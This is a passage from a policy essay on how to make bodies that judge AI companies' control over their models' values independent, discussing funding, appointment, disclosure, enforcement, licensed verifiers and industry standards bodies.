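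The objection is weaker if the body has often ruled against its sponsor on important matters, because such a body probably errs less often. The Board has such a record in decisions about posts. The trust has no public record of opposing Anthropic, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how biased its ruling would be.

### Certifying facts without having the last word

A company-created body might still help without deciding the dispute. "Too early" combines factual claims about the model and the agency with a judgment about how much imperfection to accept in a public institution. The Board or the trust could take on some of the factual claims, for example:

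- whether the company gave the agency all the records it had promised
- whether the private guidance is consistent with the published rules
- how often the model follows those rules in testing
- whether the agency's engineers could reproduce the company's test results

A legislature, a court or a specially chosen panel could then decide what followed from the facts. This division would use inside knowledge while leaving the question of who has the right to rule to people with a better claim to answer it. It also fits Buchanan and Keohane's view that a legitimate institution must let outsiders question and revise its goals, which requires reliable information.

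The Board could do some of this today in an advisory opinion, if Meta asked for one and supplied the records. The trustees have no duty to publish what they learn, and Anthropic would probably want to keep much of it confidential. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies don't have to make much public. A certificate that only Anthropic's management could read would not help the agency.

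A body of this kind could also trigger an outside review. Given the figures in the table, its two possible findings should probably have different effects. If it found that the conditions for a handover appeared to be met, a review could begin at once, because a sponsored body would rarely say so without good reason. If it found that they were not met, the agency or a legislature should still be able to start a review. Otherwise the body could prevent one, and a company could protect itself by appointing people who were very hard to convince.

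This arrangement has two difficulties. No outside institution currently has the job of completing the review, so the trigger would have no effect until a legislature or a treaty assigned that job. Also, a fact-finder can determine the outcome of a case without having a vote, as Britain largely did by reporting on Iraq to the Mandates Commission. If a reviewing panel saw only facts certified by the company's own body, the company could still get the decision it wanted, even though the panel made it. The panel would need to be able to repeat at least some of the tests itself, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

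## What changes would make such a judge more independent?

A panel able to repeat a company's tests would still need members, a budget and some way to make the company obey. Meta's Oversight Board mainly lacks secure funding, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly lacks openness. Under the Trust's 2023 terms, nobody outside the company and its stockholders could enforce the Trust's duties. The companies could fix some of these problems by rewriting their own documents, if they were willing to give up control. Other remedies need a law or an institution shared by several companies or governments.

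### Money the company cannot withhold

A sponsor could pay an endowment in full at the start. Giving the Oversight Board $30 million a year permanently would take an endowment of roughly $750 million. A large developer could afford that, since it is less than 1% of the value of the shares sold in Anthropic's listing.

The drawback of an endowment is that nobody could cut the oversight body's budget if it became lazy or incompetent. The endowment would also have to pay for computing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on extensive free access to their models. An oversight body that relied on such access might be unable to rerun a company's tests if the company withdrew it.

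The alternative is a levy on several companies, which American accounting adopted after a voluntary arrangement failed. Accounting firms used to fund their overseer, the Public Oversight Board, through their professional association. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of firms' compliance with auditor independence rules, and the association refused to pay for them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a new regulator and funded it with compulsory fees, mostly from listed companies. The accounting firms could no longer cut their overseer's budget, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved that budget and appointed the regulator's members. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the SEC removed the regulator's chairman.

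A levy on AI companies would limit how much funding an arbiter of AI values could lose by angering one of them. If five companies paid equal shares and one stopped, four-fifths of the budget would remain. But a ruling that companies should hand over their authority over AI values would threaten all five, and they might all stop paying. A legislature would therefore have to make the levy compulsory.

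### Members the company does not choose

A company could let universities, courts or consumer groups nominate some members of a handover panel, or it could divide the appointments. In international arbitration, each side usually names one arbitrator, and the two sides or their arbitrators agree on a third. If they can't agree, an outside authority appoints one. A handover panel would need the same fallback. Otherwise, the company could delay a ruling for years by rejecting every candidate.

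When each side appoints one member of a three-person panel, those members tend to favour the side that chose them. Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, studied about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments and found 34 dissents, nearly all of which favoured the side that had appointed the dissenter. The third member therefore matters most, and the company should have no more say than its critics in choosing that person.

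A lottery avoids this problem. In 2016 Ireland set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. They spent five weekends on abortion, heard from experts and campaigners, and recommended replacing the near-total ban in the constitution. Voters removed the ban in 2018 by about two to one. So a randomly selected group has already dealt with a subject on which AI companies now choose their models' defaults.

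If the judge's members were chosen by lottery, a company could not study their past writing before the draw, and they would have no reason to spend years trying to please it. A worldwide lottery is feasible. In 2022 Meta and Stanford researchers brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, though Meta chose the subject and didn't have to follow their advice.

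The main weakness of a lottery is that the people it selects depend on whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers. Someone also has to run the lottery honestly. In 2018 the Irish assembly had to drop seven replacement members because a recruiter had not followed the selection rules. Ordinary citizens are well suited to deciding how much imperfection to accept in a public agency, but they would need specialists to tell them whether a model follows its written rules.

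### Conditions and dates set in advance

Neither the Board nor the trust has conditions to apply to a handover. A company could publish some now, as the US government did before it gave up its role in internet addresses, and set a date for the first review. It would probably set more generous conditions today than when an agency was asking for its authority. With a fixed schedule, nobody would have to persuade the company to start a review.

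The rules should also put the burden of proof on the company. Suppose a panel of nine reviews the company's authority, and four members favour the company, four favour a public agency and one cannot decide. With the same members and evidence, the company keeps its authority if the agency needs five votes to gain it, but loses it if the company needs five votes to retain it.

Putting the burden on the company may make panel members hesitate to rule against it if such a ruling would immediately transfer its authority to a weak successor. A milder consequence would help. For example, the company could need an outside body's consent to change the rules that users can't override until it passed a later review.

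Conditions written years ahead may also turn out to be wrong or too vague. A company could satisfy the wording of a test while defeating its purpose, so an outside body would need some power to revise the conditions.

### What METR could publish, and what Anthropic withheld

The easiest change is to make the oversight bodies' work more public. Anthropic has already published its trust agreement, and the Oversight Board publishes its reasons and dissents. Anthropic's trustees could issue a yearly report on the advice they gave and what management did with it. Executives might then be less frank with the trustees, though delaying the report by a year or two would reduce that problem.

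METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator that the company did not create can say in public. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff worked there, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

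In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

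METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could argue this partly because Anthropic had committed to a threshold beforehand. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has published nothing comparable.

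Anthropic still controlled much of what readers could see. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

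The remaining evidence supports a wide range of views. Bot Mutiny reports these estimates from an index of benchmark scores, where 1 means no change in the rate of progress:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Sceptical readers could conclude from these numbers that progress had barely accelerated, while worried readers could conclude that it had nearly tripled. To reach a more precise conclusion, both have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

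Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since rivals would value that data. But the same reason would apply to a handover, where the arbiter would need to examine how the company trains its models. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions noted there, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Secrecy seems to be a bigger obstacle when the question is about a company's methods.

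METR's access was also by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR's team "employee-like access" and lists sensible criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and chose the evaluators. An arbiter would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

A court or a legislative committee could also read the full version in private and check that the public summary was fair. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so private review would work best with a small group that already handles secrets. A simpler reform would give the trustees the same right METR has to announce when the company has stopped them from publishing something important.

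### Someone outside who can enforce the rules

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets a public official sue the company if it breaks its promises about oversight. Anthropic's trust could have similar protection if its trust agreement gave an attorney general, a university or a consumer organisation the right to enforce it. This might add only a paragraph to the agreement, but under the 2023 terms it would need stockholders' approval, and the founders now control most of the vote.

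If only one official can sue, that official might neglect the job, or win election by promising to punish an unpopular company. Letting anyone sue would avoid this dependence on one person, but competitors could then use lawsuits to harm a rival. Elon Musk, who sued OpenAI, runs a competing AI business.

Charity law in California offers a compromise: a private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue a charity in the state's name. The outsider handles most of the case and pays for it, while the attorney general screens out bad cases. AI companies aren't charities, so a statute or contract would have to create an equivalent process. The statute or contract could let the court order only a review or the release of records, because judges have no special claim to write a model's values either.

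### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to create an overseer that no single company controls. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

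A Chinese account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, lists its planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for reporting safety incidents
- accrediting independent auditors
- clarifying how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises

None of the planned tasks concerns who should decide a model's values. If a company promised to hand over authority over those values, the last task could in principle include checking whether it kept that promise, but the companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

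The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokers and whose arbitrators were more likely to get cases if they favoured the industry. FINRA answers to the SEC, but the new body would have no government supervisor. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed the idea, expects industry to provide most of the money because testing needs expensive staff and computing.

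Choosing its leaders could be difficult too. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who has served on Anthropic's trust and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though some candidates had not yet been approached. Barnes and Christiano know the subject extremely well, but oversight bodies become less independent of one another if the same few people keep moving between them. METR's criticism of Anthropic would also carry less weight if METR's founder worked for a body that Anthropic had helped create.

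### Licensed verifiers

Legislators could instead require companies to use an outside verifier. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version called regulatory markets. A government would set the results it wanted and license private organisations to check whether companies achieved them. Each AI company would have to hire one, and the government could revoke the licence of any organisation that did the job badly.

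Licensing verifiers puts a public authority above the judge, and the verifiers could pay for better technical staff than many governments can. But if companies choose their verifier, verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The licensing agency could avoid this by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a levy. But companies would then be less able to find a verifier that understood their systems, and would have to reveal their secrets to whichever one they were assigned.

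Three bills before Congress include outside verification. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would check the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
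| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. If the developers choose and pay these auditors, the arrangement will repeat the main mistake in Gujarat's original system.

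Licensing also has to be hard to avoid. After the phone-hacking scandal at British newspapers, a 2013 royal charter created a panel to recognise press regulators that met standards of independence. Most large newspapers joined a regulator that never applied for recognition, and they faced few consequences.

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Shared principles on independent checks could make it harder for a company to move to whichever country has the weakest requirements. So far the Compact is only a proposal, and keeping humans in control of AI doesn't settle which humans should choose a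 model's values.

### When governments or rivals hold the power

The state may be a worse judge than a company-created body, though people who distrust such bodies often want the state to take over. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a split among the leaders of the main AI companies over whether government should be the only final referee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum led by the United States.

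Governments have already tried to influence the output of AI models. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, a much milder measure because it covered only the government's own purchases. An administration would have much more leverage if it could also remove the judge who decides when companies must hand over their authority. A company that controls its judge can keep its authority too long, and a government in the same position may also control the police and the tax office.

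Another danger concerns the companies' rivals. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the planned standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Both have commercial reasons to object, but their concern is fair. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became powerful enough.

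These worries are a good reason not to give any single government or group of competitors control of an arbiter, but a weaker reason to leave control with the sponsor. A panel could have some members from the company, some from several governments and some chosen by lot, with no group holding a majority. It would be slow and might often fail to agree. Deadlock normally helps whoever already has authority, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on the company.

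### A judge nobody can correct

If these reforms succeeded completely, the arbiter would have permanent funding, secure posts and binding powers, and nobody could do much if it behaved badly.

The United States had some experience of this with its independent counsels. A 1978 law let a panel of judges appoint a special prosecutor to investigate senior officials. Only the attorney general could dismiss the prosecutor, and only for good cause. The law set no firm budget or deadline. Lawrence Walsh's investigation of the Iran-Contra affair lasted more than six years. Kenneth Starr's investigation began with a property deal involving President Bill Clinton and expanded to include Clinton's sexual relationship with an intern. By 1999 both parties disliked the law, and Congress let it expire.

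An arbiter of AI values would be easier to contain, since it would have one question to answer and no power to prosecute anyone. It could have a published budget and members with fixed terms, and a court could remove members for misconduct but not for their conclusions. The company or the agency could appeal once, on the ground that the arbiter had ignored its own procedures. Each of these limits gives someone a little influence over the arbiter, so complete independence isn't a sensible goal. The most important requirement is that the company under review not hold most of that influence.

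The arbiter's own mandate could also expire unless a legislature renewed it, as the independent counsel law did. But if the company regained unsupervised authority when the mandate ran out, it would have a reason to stall until then. The restrictions on the company would therefore have to stay in place until someone appointed a new arbiter.
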